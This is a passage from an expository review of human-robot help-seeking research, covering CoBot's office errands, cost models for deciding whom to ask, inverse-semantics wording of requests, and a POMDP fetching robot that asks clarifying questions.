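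In interviews, 29 of the 30 people mentioned how the robots differed. They were more tolerant of the robot that raised false alarms than of the one that missed fruit. This preference is sensible for someone who has to correct the results. Fixing every error would take about 36 corrections with Robot F and 44 with Robot Y, and rejecting a marked leaf is probably easier than searching a picture for an unmarked strawberry. The comparison is weaker evidence about the two network designs, because Robot F was trained on 540 images and Robot Y on 145.

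These detectors are now old. *Design and Optimization of Target Detection and 3D Localization Models* (2025) presents a newer one, YOLO-MDL, for a robot that pollinates muskmelons. A current detector trained on one crop may well be more sensitive than a tired person, in which case the 2009 analysis would favour letting it work without human help. But as Lundqvist and colleagues found with cowpea plants, a modern detector's accuracy can also drop sharply when the description of the target changes. A grower would have to measure both the detector and the workers on the crop itself. Evidence from other farms may be hard to find, since Adamides and Edan, in *Human–robot collaboration systems in agricultural tasks*, counted only 27 distinct projects on human-robot collaboration in farming over 21 years.

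The four arrangements apply one rule to every object in a picture. A robot with a modern detector that gives calibrated confidence scores could instead pick the obvious melons itself and ask a person only about the doubtful ones. These questions can remove false alarms, but they can't recover a melon that the detector never proposed, so the robot should use a lower threshold for proposing an object than for picking it without asking. It would then ask about some melons it would otherwise have missed, and the person could answer without searching the whole field.

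## An office robot that asked passers-by for help

CoBot was a robot that ran errands in an office building at Carnegie Mellon University. Manuela Veloso headed the project, and her colleagues included Stephanie Rosenthal and Joydeep Biswas. The melon experiments had people there to find melons, and Fong's rover had operators to drive it, but CoBot had nobody assigned to it. When it needed help, it asked whoever was nearby, and those people had their own work to do.

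CoBot could drive around the building by itself, but it had no arms, so it couldn't press a lift button, open a door or pick up a cup of coffee. In *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) gave each action a probability of success and had the robot ask for help when that probability fell below a threshold. The probability of opening a door was zero, so CoBot always asked, with no confidence score to calibrate. Uncertainty mattered only for tasks CoBot could sometimes do, mainly working out where it was.

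The designers called the arrangement *symbiotic autonomy*. The robot does what it can alone and asks people for the rest, and in return it runs errands for them. Rosenthal and colleagues contrast this with Fong's collaborative control, where, as they see it, one side helps the other and gets nothing back. (That is a little unfair to the rover, which was after all exploring on its operator's behalf.)

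### One errand by lift

*Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes a later robot, CoBot-2, that served four floors. For example, a woman on the seventh floor might want it to take a printout to a colleague on the ninth.

She books the errand on a website. A scheduler estimates how long the driving, the lift and the handover will take, and either fits the errand in or offers her another time. A planner then chooses a route by weighing the length of each stretch of corridor, whether the robot can manage it alone and how the people there feel about the robot, so it can favour a corridor where people enjoy watching the robot go by. It also marks three places where the robot will have to stop for help: outside the lift, inside it on the starting floor, and inside it on the destination floor. The Carnegie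 Mellon Robotics Institute's *CoBot Mobile Service Robots* describes the robots as aware of their limitations. For the lift, this awareness amounts to three stops marked on a map before CoBot sets off, whereas Fong's rover identified its need for help only when it ran into trouble.

At the woman's door, the robot announces what it has come for and asks her to press "Done" when it can go. It doesn't check that she has loaded anything. It relies on her button press instead of a sensor that could recognise every object people might want to send.

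At the lift, CoBot says "Please push the up/down button" to anyone there. It shows the two lifts on its screen, asks the person to choose the one that is coming, asks them to hold the door and drives in. Inside, it asks someone to press nine and tell it when they get there. If that person speaks up on the eighth floor by mistake, CoBot drives out, reads a marker on the ceiling with an infrared camera, finds that it is on the wrong floor and asks for the lift again. A wrong answer leads to only one extra ride, so the robot can accept an answer from anyone. The researchers also trained a classifier to read the floor number on the lift's display, so that the robot would need to ask a person for it only as a fallback.

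On the ninth floor, the robot asks the colleague to press "Done". If nobody does, it marks the errand as complete and leaves, possibly with the printout still on board. If it waits more than five minutes for help with the lift, it emails the research group.

Veloso and colleagues ran CoBot-2 for two hours every weekday for two weeks. More than a hundred people in the building registered to use it. The robot completed 140 errands, which took 9 hours and 13 minutes and covered 8.7 kilometres. It had travelled more than 100 kilometres in its lifetime, including these errands.

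| What the robot was doing | Time |
|---|---|
| Driving | 6 h 17 min |
| Waiting for someone to move out of its way | 36 min |
| Waiting for help with the lift | 1 h 2 min |
| Waiting for help at the start or end of an errand | 1 h 18 min |

The robot therefore spent a quarter of its working time waiting for help, an average of one minute per errand. Sixty-six errands needed the lift. If each involved one ride and the usual four requests, people in and around the lift dealt with about 264 requests in two weeks. The table counts only the robot's time. Nobody recorded how long the helpers spent, or how long other passengers waited in the lift while its door was held open.

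### When nobody comes

Emailing the research group for help works only as long as the group exists. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) also let the robot leave the lift, find someone in an office and bring that person back.

This is a bigger favour than pressing a button on one's way upstairs, so the researchers first surveyed 50 people about what they would accept. If someone was in an office and someone might be at the lift, 60% said the robot should try the lift first. For making coffee, 80% said it should try the kitchen first. Most would walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17% would come from anywhere in the building. Their willingness also depended on whether they were in a meeting, how recently the robot had asked them and how often it had asked that week.

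People particularly disliked a wasted trip. If they had walked to the lift and found nobody else there, 69% said they would help again within eight hours, compared with 47% if they had found someone who could have pressed the button. The respondents had answered an advertisement for research participants and were judging imagined situations, so the results are better evidence of which factors matter than of how often a real office worker would get up to help.

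The robot first goes to the lift and waits for someone to come by. To decide how long it should wait, Rosenthal and Veloso tried modelling arrivals as a Poisson process, in which people turn up at random at a steady average rate. Under this model, a robot that started waiting never left, because the expected remaining wait stays the same however long it has already waited. They then used a rule for the "ski rental" problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last rents until the rent paid equals the price of skis, and then buys. If fetching someone should take three minutes, the robot waits three minutes and then goes. The search for help should then take at most about six minutes, twice as long as if the robot had left at once.

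Once it leaves, the robot compares offices by expected cost. In simplified notation, the cost of trying an office is

T + a[A + w(W + uU + (1 − e)(F + R)) + (1 − w)R] + (1 − a)R

The capital letters are costs, and the small letters are probabilities:

- T is the cost of the robot's trip to the office, A of interrupting the person and W of the person's walk to the lift.
- U is the cost of a wasted walk, F of an attempt that fails and R of having to look for someone else.
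- a is the chance that the person is in, and w the chance that they agree.
- u is the chance that someone else has reached the lift meanwhile, and e the chance that the help works.

Calculating R exactly would require considering every order in which the robot could visit the remaining offices, so the researchers replaced it with a fixed penalty larger than the cost of any successful request.

Suppose two people are certainly in their offices and would certainly succeed at the task. Interrupting either costs 3, looking for someone else costs 20, and the average cost of a wasted walk, uU, is 1.5. One of them, a man next to the lift, helped this morning, so the chance that he agrees is only 0.3, while T and W are 1 each. The other, a woman further along, hasn't helped for weeks, so her chance is 0.8, while T and W are 3 each. The total cost is 18.75 for his office and 13.6 for hers, so the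 robot goes to hers.

In simulations with 28 offices, someone passed the lift every five minutes on average on one floor and every ten on another. A robot that only waited by the lift took that long on average to find help. A robot that went straight to the offices almost always found help in under three minutes but interrupted someone every time. A robot that waited first and then searched took a length of time in between, and this halved the number of office visits on the busier floor and cut it by 20% on the quieter one. Random arrivals would produce roughly the same reductions, since someone would turn up during a three-minute wait 45% of the time on the busier floor and 26% on the quieter one.

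In the real building, a robot that only waited at first found help after an average of one minute, because curious people were following it around. That average covers 66 errands by lift, apparently those of the two-week deployment. When Rosenthal and Veloso later tried the new method, the novelty had worn off, and the robot waited an average of 190 seconds at the lift before going to look for someone. They compare this favourably with the five to ten minutes that waiting alone would take, which is too generous because the 190 seconds don't include the search that follows. The change between the two trials is more useful to a designer, since it suggests that people will be less helpful after a month than during a short trial of a new robot.

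### Asking where it was

CoBot could usually find its own position without help. In the 2010 experiment, it used the strength of wifi signals to maintain a large set of guesses about where it was. Its position was uncertain when the guesses were widely spread or called for different next moves, such as turning or going straight on. When it asked for help, the person with it tapped its position on a map. The robot then scattered its guesses around that spot to allow for an imprecise tap.

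Rosenthal and colleagues compared different rules for when to ask on an 818-metre route to twelve meetings.

| The robot asks when its guesses | Questions | Seconds driving | Seconds waiting for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| (never asks) | 0 | 1,666 | 0 |
| are widely spread | 25 | 1,523 | 200 |
| disagree about the next move | 38 | 1,495 | 304 |
| do either | 62 | 1,511 | 496 |
| do both | 8 | 1,547 | 64 |

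Every rule for asking saved driving time, mostly because the robot no longer had to turn back after overshooting rooms and junctions. But once stops for replanning were included, only the strictest rule saved time. The robot took 1,653 seconds under that rule, compared with 1,692 when it never asked and 2,015 when it asked at either sign of doubt. Eight interruptions are a lot to save 39 seconds, although a visitor may also value not being led past the right door.

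Under the strictest rule, the robot never asked a question in a corridor, whereas under the rule based only on spread, it asked 16 of its 25 questions there. A robot that is unsure whether it is ten or fifteen metres along a corridor should keep going either way, so an answer would change its position estimate but not its action. Testing whether an answer would change the robot's action is more practical than Fong and colleagues' proposal to count the bits in an answer, because an answer can be informative without changing the next move.

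Five visitors who had never been in the building then followed CoBot to four meetings each. It fetched them drinks, told them about their hosts and sometimes asked where it was. Four of the five felt that it asked too often. Four said they would use it again, and the fifth said he would if it asked less. The visitors got nearly the same number of questions but differed in how much they minded, so a single value for the burden of asking can't represent them all.

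### People as sources of observations

CoBot has a visitor beside it on some errands but travels alone on most. If it gets lost while alone, whether anyone can help depends on the route it has taken. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) includes this in the robot's planning by extending the POMDP, a model in which a robot keeps probabilities for a state it can't see directly. In the extended model, the human observation provider POMDP (HOP-POMDP), a person provides observations, such as where the robot is, but doesn't direct it, unlike the helper who told Ferrer's robot to spin left.

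Each person has a known location, usually an office, and can help only when the robot is there. They also have an availability α, the chance that they answer at all, an accuracy η, the chance that an answer is right, and a cost λ that the robot pays for an answer. A request then has three possible results:

- no answer, with probability 1 − α
- the right location, with probability αη
- a wrong location, with probability α(1 − η)

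If someone answers 70% of the time and 90% of those answers are right, the robot has a 63% chance of getting a right answer, a 7% chance of getting a wrong one and a 30% chance of getting none. The basic expected-cost rule includes the accuracy, as h, but not the chance that nobody answers.

The robot also has to plan differently for people than for noisy sensors. It can average out the noise in a sonar by taking ten readings, but a person asked the same question ten times will give the same answer or stop responding. So if nobody replies, the robot takes the best action that doesn't involve asking.

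In the model, a longer route can be better if it passes people who are more likely to answer. Suppose a short corridor has four offices whose occupants each answer 20% of the time, and a longer corridor has four whose occupants each answer 60% of the time. The chance that at least one person answers is 59% on the short route and 97% on the long one. Rosenthal and colleagues used availability data from a study of 78 offices to plan a trip past 37 offices on the north side of their building. With a reward of 100 for arriving and a penalty of 1 per question, the robot's planned route was longer than the shortest path but passed more people who were likely to answer. They expect more trips to succeed this way, which follows from the model, but they report only the planned route, not how many trips succeeded.

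Two of the penalties for asking people look too low. A person who hears the robot at the door and ignores it has still been interrupted, but the robot incurs no penalty when a person doesn't answer, on the grounds that an ignored request bothered nobody. Every question in the building test also carries the same penalty, so the robot will most often ask the people who are usually in and usually answer. The 2012 office search corrects for this by counting recent requests.

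Designers rarely know α and η in advance, so the robot learns them as it works. It usually follows its current plan but sometimes tries a random action, such as asking someone it would otherwise have passed. When nobody answers, the robot may not know whose door it is at, so it lowers its estimate for every office where it might be, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. As a result, a reliable person's estimate can fall because a neighbour was absent. The robot makes a new plan only when a statistical test shows that the estimates have changed significantly.

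In a simulation with two people whose availabilities were 0.7 and 0.4, the method estimated them at 0.67 and 0.41. It recalculated its plan 20 to 30 times, while earlier methods needed between a thousand and a million recalculations on problems of similar size. Learning still took 1,000 to 2,000 runs. At the pace of the two-week deployment, 1,000 errands would take over three months, and some people will have changed offices by then.

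Learning also reduced the robot's average reward to 3.0, compared with 4.7 for a version that never experimented and 5.6 for one that knew the true values from the start. Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer the version that experiments, because the one that never did received very little reward whenever it happened to start on the path with the less available person.

### What to put in the question

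The accuracy η depends on the question as well as the person. Someone who comes out of an office and is asked by a robot where it is may not know what sort of answer it needs. In *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*, Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009) studied what such a question should contain. The robot can give some context, such as what it sees nearby. It can also offer its own guess, say that it is unsure, or ask which features the person used to answer. A CoBot that did all of this might say that it is at a junction near a kitchen and thinks this is the seventh floor but isn't certain, then ask where it is and how the person can tell.

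The same three researchers later ran two experiments on these ingredients, in which a hidden person controlled the robot. In one, a toy robot asked about the shapes of blocks while people built with them. In the other, a mobile robot asked about its location while it led people through a building. Participants were under time pressure and could ignore the questions. In *Ask The Right Question*, Goodwin (2012) reports that people answered more carefully when the robot said it was unsure, and that the robot had to put its question in context to get a correct answer. People didn't seem to notice that the robot was unsure, even though they responded more readily when it said so.

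The same combination of ingredients produced the most accurate answers for both blocks and locations, and it did better than the combination that a group of specialists in human-robot interaction had predicted would be best. If the specialists guessed wrong and the participants didn't notice what had influenced them, a designer can't rely on either group to choose the wording and has to measure how often people answer correctly.

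Sharing the robot's own guess needs particular care because it shows people what kind of answer is wanted but also encourages them to agree. In the same way, a computer's mark on a leaf can persuade someone that the leaf is a melon. CoBot showed its visitors a map and had them point to a place, which takes more thought than saying yes.

Wording can also affect whether anyone helps. *Help Me Please* (Srinivasan and Takayama, 2016) examines the politeness strategies a robot can use. According to politeness theory in linguistics, the bigger the favour, the more a speaker has to soften the request. By that standard, CoBot's "please" may be enough when it asks someone to press a lift button, but not when it asks them to walk down the corridor. But it is unclear how far the rules of politeness between people apply to machines. *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans* cites an experiment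 by Yamamoto and colleagues in which people responded well to a request from a human over a remote link but ignored a robot's command.

Another weakness of CoBot's lift requests is that they address nobody in particular, so each person in a group may leave it to the others to help. Backhaus (2018) recommends in *Somebody help me, please?!* that a robot address one person directly, preferably someone already looking at it.

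### People who never agreed to help

CoBot asked for help from people who had not agreed beforehand to work for it. The woman who sent the printout chose to use the robot and saved herself a trip, but a stranger waiting for the lift did part of her errand by pressing nine and holding the door.

Veloso and colleagues reply that lift passengers are already pressing buttons, so helping takes them very little effort, and that people help because it keeps the robot available to run errands for them too. The first point is convincing for pressing a button but less so for holding a door, and it doesn't apply to the office search, because a person at a desk wasn't already on the way somewhere. The second is true of the people in the building as a group but not of each person. Veloso and colleagues report that even people who had never booked an errand helped the robot in and out of the lift. They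 offer this as evidence of goodwill, but it is also evidence that some people helped and got nothing back.

Accounts differ on how spontaneous the help was. Liebner (2019) says the CoBot work relied on people who were instructed to help, and tested a different robot at doors and lifts with 20 people who had no instructions. Veloso and colleagues mention no such instructions for the two-week deployment, only emails and posters announcing when the robot would be running. But people in a university building that houses robotics researchers are probably more patient with a stranded robot than most.

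In a hospital or a shopping centre, the robot would also have to consider whom to ask. Backhaus advises against approaching children, elderly people or people with physical disabilities first, because the robot can't easily tell whether they are able to help, and against asking anyone who is busy or carrying something. Passers-by on a street will probably never send the robot on an errand, so it can't return the favour. Yu (2024) describes persuading bystanders to give up their time as a major challenge for such robots, and tests requests that turn helping into a small game, so that the person has some fun.

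Asking less often, and asking people who don't mind, would answer part of the objection. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues explain that a robot that asks too often or at the wrong moment may annoy people, while one that asks too seldom may not finish its tasks. Their model of how helpful people are to an office robot accounts for both the individual and the situation. But a robot that learns who is most helpful can keep asking the same people, so its designers need to include a penalty in its planning that grows with each request to the same person.

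## A furniture-assembly robot that chose the words of its requests

*Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) describes furniture-assembly robots that composed each request for the scene in front of them by predicting how a person would understand it. CoBot could say the same thing at every lift because anyone standing there knows which button to press. A furniture-assembly robot can't rely on a stock sentence in the same way, because many parts look similar, and the part it needs and that part's location change from one failure to the next. A longer journal article, *Recovering from failure by asking for help* (Tellex, Li and colleagues, 2015), presents the same method.

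The robots were KUKA youBots, small wheeled machines with an arm, and they built LACK tables from IKEA. A table took 48 steps and about ten minutes without failures, but a failure occurred roughly every two minutes. Polhemus (2014), in *Stefanie Tellex Wins Best Paper Award (Video Of Her Talk Below)*, quotes Tellex as wanting the robots to recover "without requiring a roboticist around to help them".

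### From a failed step to a request

The assembly program represents the scene as a list of true-or-false statements, such as "the robot is holding this leg" or "the tabletop is face up". Each step of the plan has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and postconditions, which should be true afterwards. For example, after the step of picking up a leg, the robot should be holding it. If the gripper misses the leg, that postcondition stays false and the program pauses the assembly.

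The program then works out what a person could do to make the statement true, using a model of helpful actions that the researchers wrote in advance. The result is a symbolic command, roughly "give leg 2 to robot 1", which it still has to put into words.

After speaking, the robot waits up to 60 seconds and keeps checking whether the condition is true. The person doesn't have to reply, as with the iCub's request to move an object closer. If the condition becomes true, no matter how the person did it, the robot says "Thank you, I'll take it from here." If 60 seconds pass first, it says "Never mind, I'll take it from here" and moves on to another part of the assembly.

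This approach depends on knowing where everything is, so the researchers used VICON, a motion-capture system that tracked every robot, person and furniture part in the room. A household robot with a camera on its head would find it much harder to tell whether a step had failed.

### Choosing the sentence

The program builds candidate sentences from a small grammar, with verbs such as "give" and "flip", names such as "the white leg" and prepositions such as "near" and "under". It chooses among them using the Generalized Grounding Graph, software that Tellex and others had developed to work out which objects, places and actions the words in a person's command refer to. In *inverse semantics*, the robot uses this software in reverse. It starts from the action it needs and looks for a sentence that the software would match to that action, using the software's interpretation as an estimate of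 the person's.

In simplified notation, the score of a sentence s is the probability that the listener understands it as the wanted action a:

P(a | s) = [sum of fit(s, g) over readings g in which the person does a] ÷ [sum of fit(s, g) over all readings g]

A reading g assigns a physical object, place or action to each phrase in the sentence. Its fit is the probability that every phrase matches its assignment. The software calculates this by multiplying the probabilities for the separate phrases, which it learned mainly from 326 requests that online workers wrote for 21 videos of people assembling furniture. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if all readings are equally likely before the robot speaks.

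Suppose one white leg lies on the floor beside the robot and another lies on a black table, out of the robot's reach. The robot can pick up the near leg itself but needs a person to hand it the far one. There is also a black leg on the floor and a tabletop that someone could flip over. Three possible requests compare as follows, using invented values for the fits.

| Request | Give far white leg | Give near white leg | Give black leg | Flip tabletop | Score |
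|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Help me" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| "Hand me the white leg" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| "Hand me the white leg that is on the black table" | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.89 |

Naming the location slightly reduces the fit with the wanted action, because one more phrase has to match. But it reduces the fit with the other actions much more, so the score nearly doubles. Tellex and colleagues also tested a simpler version with no listener model, which looks only at the fit with the wanted action. That version picks "Hand me the white leg", since adding a phrase can never raise the fit. (By the same standard, "Help me" would beat both.)

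Scoring every reading of every sentence is slow, so the program first makes a shortlist with the simpler version and applies the full formula only to the sentences on it. Short sentences are more likely to make the shortlist, and if the shortlist is too small, it may leave out the only clear sentence.

The assumption that all readings start out equally likely is also doubtful. A person who can see that the near leg is within the robot's reach may guess that the robot means the other one, and then the short request is enough. The formula doesn't account for such guesses, so the robot will sometimes choose a longer sentence than the listener needs.

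In the expected-cost rule, the helper's chance of answering correctly, h, was fixed. A robot that composes its own requests can raise h, and doing so adds only a few seconds of speech.

### What people did with the requests

Tellex and colleagues first tested the wording online. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw a picture of a scene and one request, then chose which of five videos showed the requested action. The test covered four scenes with five actions each.

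| Request | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 20% |
| "Help me" | 21% |
| Template, such as "Please hand me part 2" | 47% |
| Composed without a listener model | 52.3% |
| Composed with a listener model | 64.3% |
| Written by the researchers | 94% |

Much of the gain came from naming the action. "Part 2" means nothing to someone who can't see the part numbers, but the templates still did more than twice as well as "Help me", presumably because the verb ruled out some of the videos. The version with a listener model scored another 12 points higher than the version without one, a statistically significant difference.

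Ambiguous wording caused most of the remaining errors. Many people confused the white leg "near" the black table with the one "under" it. The researchers' own sentences could use "next to", which the robot's grammar lacked. The researchers had also refined those sentences by testing them on the same website, so 94% is closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary person would achieve without preparation.

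They then put 16 people in a room with the robots for 15 minutes each. Each person sat behind a whiteboard working on a different assembly task and helped only when a robot asked. The robots said "Please help me" to half of them and used the listener model to word their requests to the other half. The researchers had left a tabletop upside down and a part out of reach, which made some failures certain.

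| | "Please help me" | Listener model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help given without errors | 57.1% | 77.6% | 0.039 |
| Help successful within 60 seconds | 70.3% | 80% | 0.174 |
| Time to help, excluding hand-offs | 33.3 s | 25.1 s | 0.092 |

Only the reduction in errors is statistically significant by the usual standard, so the paper's claim that people also helped faster is weakly supported. People who heard the specific requests rated the robots much better at communicating what help they needed.

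The request "Help me" did no better than chance online but succeeded 70% of the time in person. People in the room had seen a list of actions that might help and could try one after another until the robot thanked them, while online workers had only one guess. Vague wording mainly wastes the helper's time when a wrong attempt does no damage, but it could cause harm if the robot were asking for medicine or for someone to cut a cable.

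About half of the 102 requests were for hand-offs, in which the person places a part in the robot's gripper. People found these difficult even after practising. Clearer wording can't make the hand-off itself less awkward, and Tellex and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead ask the person to put the part on the ground nearby. Some participants also replied with questions of their own, which the robots couldn't answer.

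The experimenters also had to step in 19 times to prevent damage to the hardware, 15 times because old software was stuck in a loop and 5 times because a program had crashed. These 39 interventions in four hours, about one every six minutes, show that the robots still needed a roboticist nearby. The researchers propose sending some requests to technical support and others to untrained users, since an untrained user could not repair a software loop however the request was worded.

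### When the robot is wrong about the scene

The formula scores a sentence using the robot's own record of the room. If a third white leg lay on the black table, hidden from the robot's cameras, the robot would still calculate a score of 0.89 for its longest request. The true score would be 0.47, no better than the robot's score for the short request. If the robot has mistaken a brown table for a black one, the person may look for a table that isn't there. The 2014 experiments largely avoided such errors by using VICON.

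A robot can also fail to notice that something has gone wrong, and then it never asks for help. Without motion capture, a designer might give a vision-language model a recording of the attempt and ask it whether the step succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models this way on 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model judges correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on close contact between parts, the tasks most like screwing in a table leg.

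The models did well when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on whether two parts were touching. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one model, Gemma 4, and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. For a robot that asks for help only after detecting a failure, wrongly assuming success is worse than wrongly assuming failure, because the robot then starts the next step with a half-attached leg. Cropping the video to the relevant part raised the best model's average by only about two points. None of the tests used force sensors, although some of the recordings included force data. A robot that can sense a screw tightening may not need to judge by sight.

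A robot that notices a failure may still choose the wrong remedy, and a bare instruction gives the person little chance to spot the mistake. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) proposes telling the person why the step failed instead. In the study, non-experts supervising a pick-and-place robot chose the right recovery significantly more often when its explanation included the context of the failure than when it named only the failed action. Someone who hears that the leg is out of reach can push the table closer, even if the robot was going to ask them to hand it the leg.

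### When the listener knows less than the model assumes

Tellex and colleagues used the same listener model for everyone, although people differ in what they know. In *Single Assembly Robot in Search of Human Partner*, Knepper, Tellex and colleagues give the example "Please hand me the white table leg near you", which does take account of where the person is.

Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, including Tellex, measured how much this matters in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026). In their browser game, one person writes a robot's help request and others try to carry it out. Players count as "experts" because their screens show labels or instructions that "novices" don't see, not because of their training. In one task, players had to connect two robot parts with invented names such as "Vornak".

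| What the request contained | Experts succeeded | Novices succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Part names only | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and visible features | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Visible features only | 85.7% | 68.8% |

The people who described colours and shapes may also have written more carefully in other ways, so the descriptions may not explain the whole difference. But nothing here suggests that describing a part as well as naming it made things harder for experts. The gap between experts and novices was smallest in a task where novices could learn room names by walking around. Ekpo and colleagues conclude that a request should prioritise whatever the listener can't easily discover while helping.

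They also adapted the two 2014 scoring methods to choose among requests that people had already written. The version without a listener model chose requests that worked for 87.5% of experts and 25% of novices. The version with a single model for all listeners chose requests that worked for 62.5% of each group, which was better for novices but worse for experts. The result shows how a model of an average listener can fit both experts and novices poorly, but each method chose only eight requests, too few to rank the methods.

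### Requests written by language models

A language model removes the limits of the 2014 grammar, since it can use phrases like "next to" or describe a part nobody listed in advance. Ekpo and colleagues had three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, write one request for each of eight scenes, and 70 people tried to follow them. Experts succeeded 73.9% of the time and novices 57.5%. Novices did better with these requests than with human-written ones in all four tasks, though the researchers collected the two sets of results separately. The researchers didn't tell the models whether an expert or a novice would read the request. Telling them would be an obvious next test.

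A description can be fluent and still fail to pick out one object. In *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) had models describe an object in a photograph so that someone else could find it. People found the right object from about 60% of GPT-4o's descriptions and about 90% of human ones, written or spoken. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to be brief, its success rate fell to 52%. These models are now old, but they made the errors the 2014 formula was meant to prevent. Some descriptions fit several objects, and some included details the listener didn't need.

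Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, again used a listener model, this time for training. They trained one model to predict where a person would look after each word of a description, then rewarded a second model for descriptions that drew the predicted gaze to the right object. With human listeners, success rose from 75.2% to as much as 80%, while the average description shrank from 15.4 words to as few as 4. Training with listener models that didn't predict gaze raised success further, to as much as 86%, but lengthened the average description to as many as 24.4 words.

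Whether a robot should use the longer descriptions depends on how much delay or harm a misunderstanding would cause. At 150 words a minute, 20 extra words add about eight seconds to a request, or about 13 minutes over a hundred requests. If they prevent six misunderstandings, each of which would have kept the furniture robot waiting for its full minute, they save six minutes. The furniture robot should therefore keep its requests short, while a robot asking someone to pass one of two medicine bottles should use the extra words.

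## Fetching robots that check which object is wanted

A fetching robot hands people the objects they ask for, and it may need to ask a question first to identify the right one. *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* (Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, 2017) describes one such robot, a two-armed Baxter in Stefanie Tellex's laboratory at Brown University. The robot stood at a table with six items on it. When it was unsure which one the person wanted, it held its gripper over its best guess and asked, "this one?"

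### Deciding whether to ask

Whitney and colleagues model the exchange as a POMDP whose hidden state is the item the person wants. The robot also stores the last item it asked about, which it needs to interpret a "no". At each step it can wait, point at an item and ask about it, or pick an item, which ends the exchange. The researchers first set each action's penalty to match the seconds it takes, then tuned the penalties in simulations and a small pilot study.

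| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pick the wanted item | +10 |
| Pick another item | −12.5 |
| Point and ask | −6 |
| Wait | −1 |

The robot observes speech and gesture. Software transcribes what the person says, and the robot separates answers such as "yeah" or "nope" from the rest. It compares the remaining words individually, ignoring their order, with a short vocabulary for each item. A depth camera tracks the person's head and wrist, and the line through them shows where the person is pointing. The model allows for a typical pointing error of 0.15 radians, or about nine degrees, and assumes that people answer questions truthfully 99% of the time.

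Suppose two green markers lie among bowls and spoons, and the person says "green marker" without pointing. With the published settings, and vocabularies of equal length, each word that fits an item makes it six times as likely relative to an item the word doesn't fit. The robot therefore gives each marker a probability of 47%. Picking one immediately would score −1.8 on average, while asking about one and acting on the answer would score 2.6, so the robot asks. If the person says "no", the probability of the other marker rises to 89%. This follows from updating the probabilities, so nobody had to program it as a separate rule. Picking the other marker then scores 7.6 on average. A second question would take 6 off the score and could add at most 2.4, so the robot picks that marker.

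### Sixteen people and six items

In the user study, 16 people each made 54 requests by voice and gesture. The items were two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons. Half the people stood 1.2 metres from items spaced 45 centimetres apart, and the other half stood 3.2 metres from items spaced 15 centimetres apart. From 3.2 metres away, neighbouring items are only about 0.05 radians apart, a third of the pointing error that the model allows for, so the robot can hardly tell from a gesture which of two neighbouring spoons the person wants.

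Each participant used three versions of the robot. One never asked questions. Another always asked at least one question and kept asking until its confidence reached 95%. The third followed the POMDP. The table compares the POMDP version with the other two.

| Compared with | Time, crowded layout | Accuracy, crowded layout | Time, spread-out layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 0.59 s slower (not significant) | 11.1 points higher | no significant difference |
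| Always asking | 1.05 s faster | no significant difference | 3.28 s faster |

In the spread-out layout, all three versions chose the right item more than 97% of the time, so the questions of the always-asking version were almost pure delay. Over both layouts together, the POMDP version was 2.17 seconds, or 25%, faster than always asking. (The paper also says it was 5.21% faster than never asking, but the times differed by only 0.03 seconds, so that figure must be the gain in accuracy.)

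Timing stopped when the robot chose an item, before any handover. This favors the version that never asks, because the measured times leave out the time needed to correct a wrong choice. If correcting each wrong item in the crowded layout had taken 20 seconds, asking would have saved an average of 2.2 seconds per request by reducing mistakes by 11.1 percentage points, more than the 0.59 seconds it added.

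In the crowded layout, asking questions constantly gave slightly lower average accuracy than the POMDP, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had expected constant questions to give the highest accuracy. But the speech recogniser repeatedly misrecognised "yes" as "hand", and each extra question was another opportunity for such a mistake. For a robot that relies on spoken answers, h in the expected-cost rule must therefore also account for speech-recognition errors.

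The version that never asked could also be slow. When it was unsure, it could only wait for more speech or another gesture, and the exchange stalled because the person didn't know it was waiting. A question would have told the person that the robot needed more information.

Six of the 16 people wrongly thought the robot understood phrases such as "to the left of". Its model treats each word separately, so "the spoon to the left of the bowl" even counts as evidence for a bowl. The robot recovered by asking, and people apparently assumed it had understood the sentence. Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* adds that some participants thought the robot was tracking their gaze. People who believe this may start relying on glances that the robot can't detect.

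### Two doubts behind one question

The Brown robot had the name and position of every item in advance, so it was unsure only about which one the person wanted. A household robot may also be unsure whether it has recognised an object correctly. If the woman who takes heart tablets asks for "my tablets" and the shelf also holds painkillers, the robot may be unsure both which medicine she means and whether the left bottle contains the heart tablets.

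If a robot asks a woman "Do you want your heart tablets?" and she says yes, her answer confirms which medicine she wants but not which bottle contains it. If the robot is 90% sure of the label and 99% sure of her answer, the chance of bringing the right bottle is still only about 89%. Holding its gripper over the left bottle and asking "this one?" is safer, because her "yes" covers both the medicine and the bottle, provided she can recognise the bottle from where she sits.

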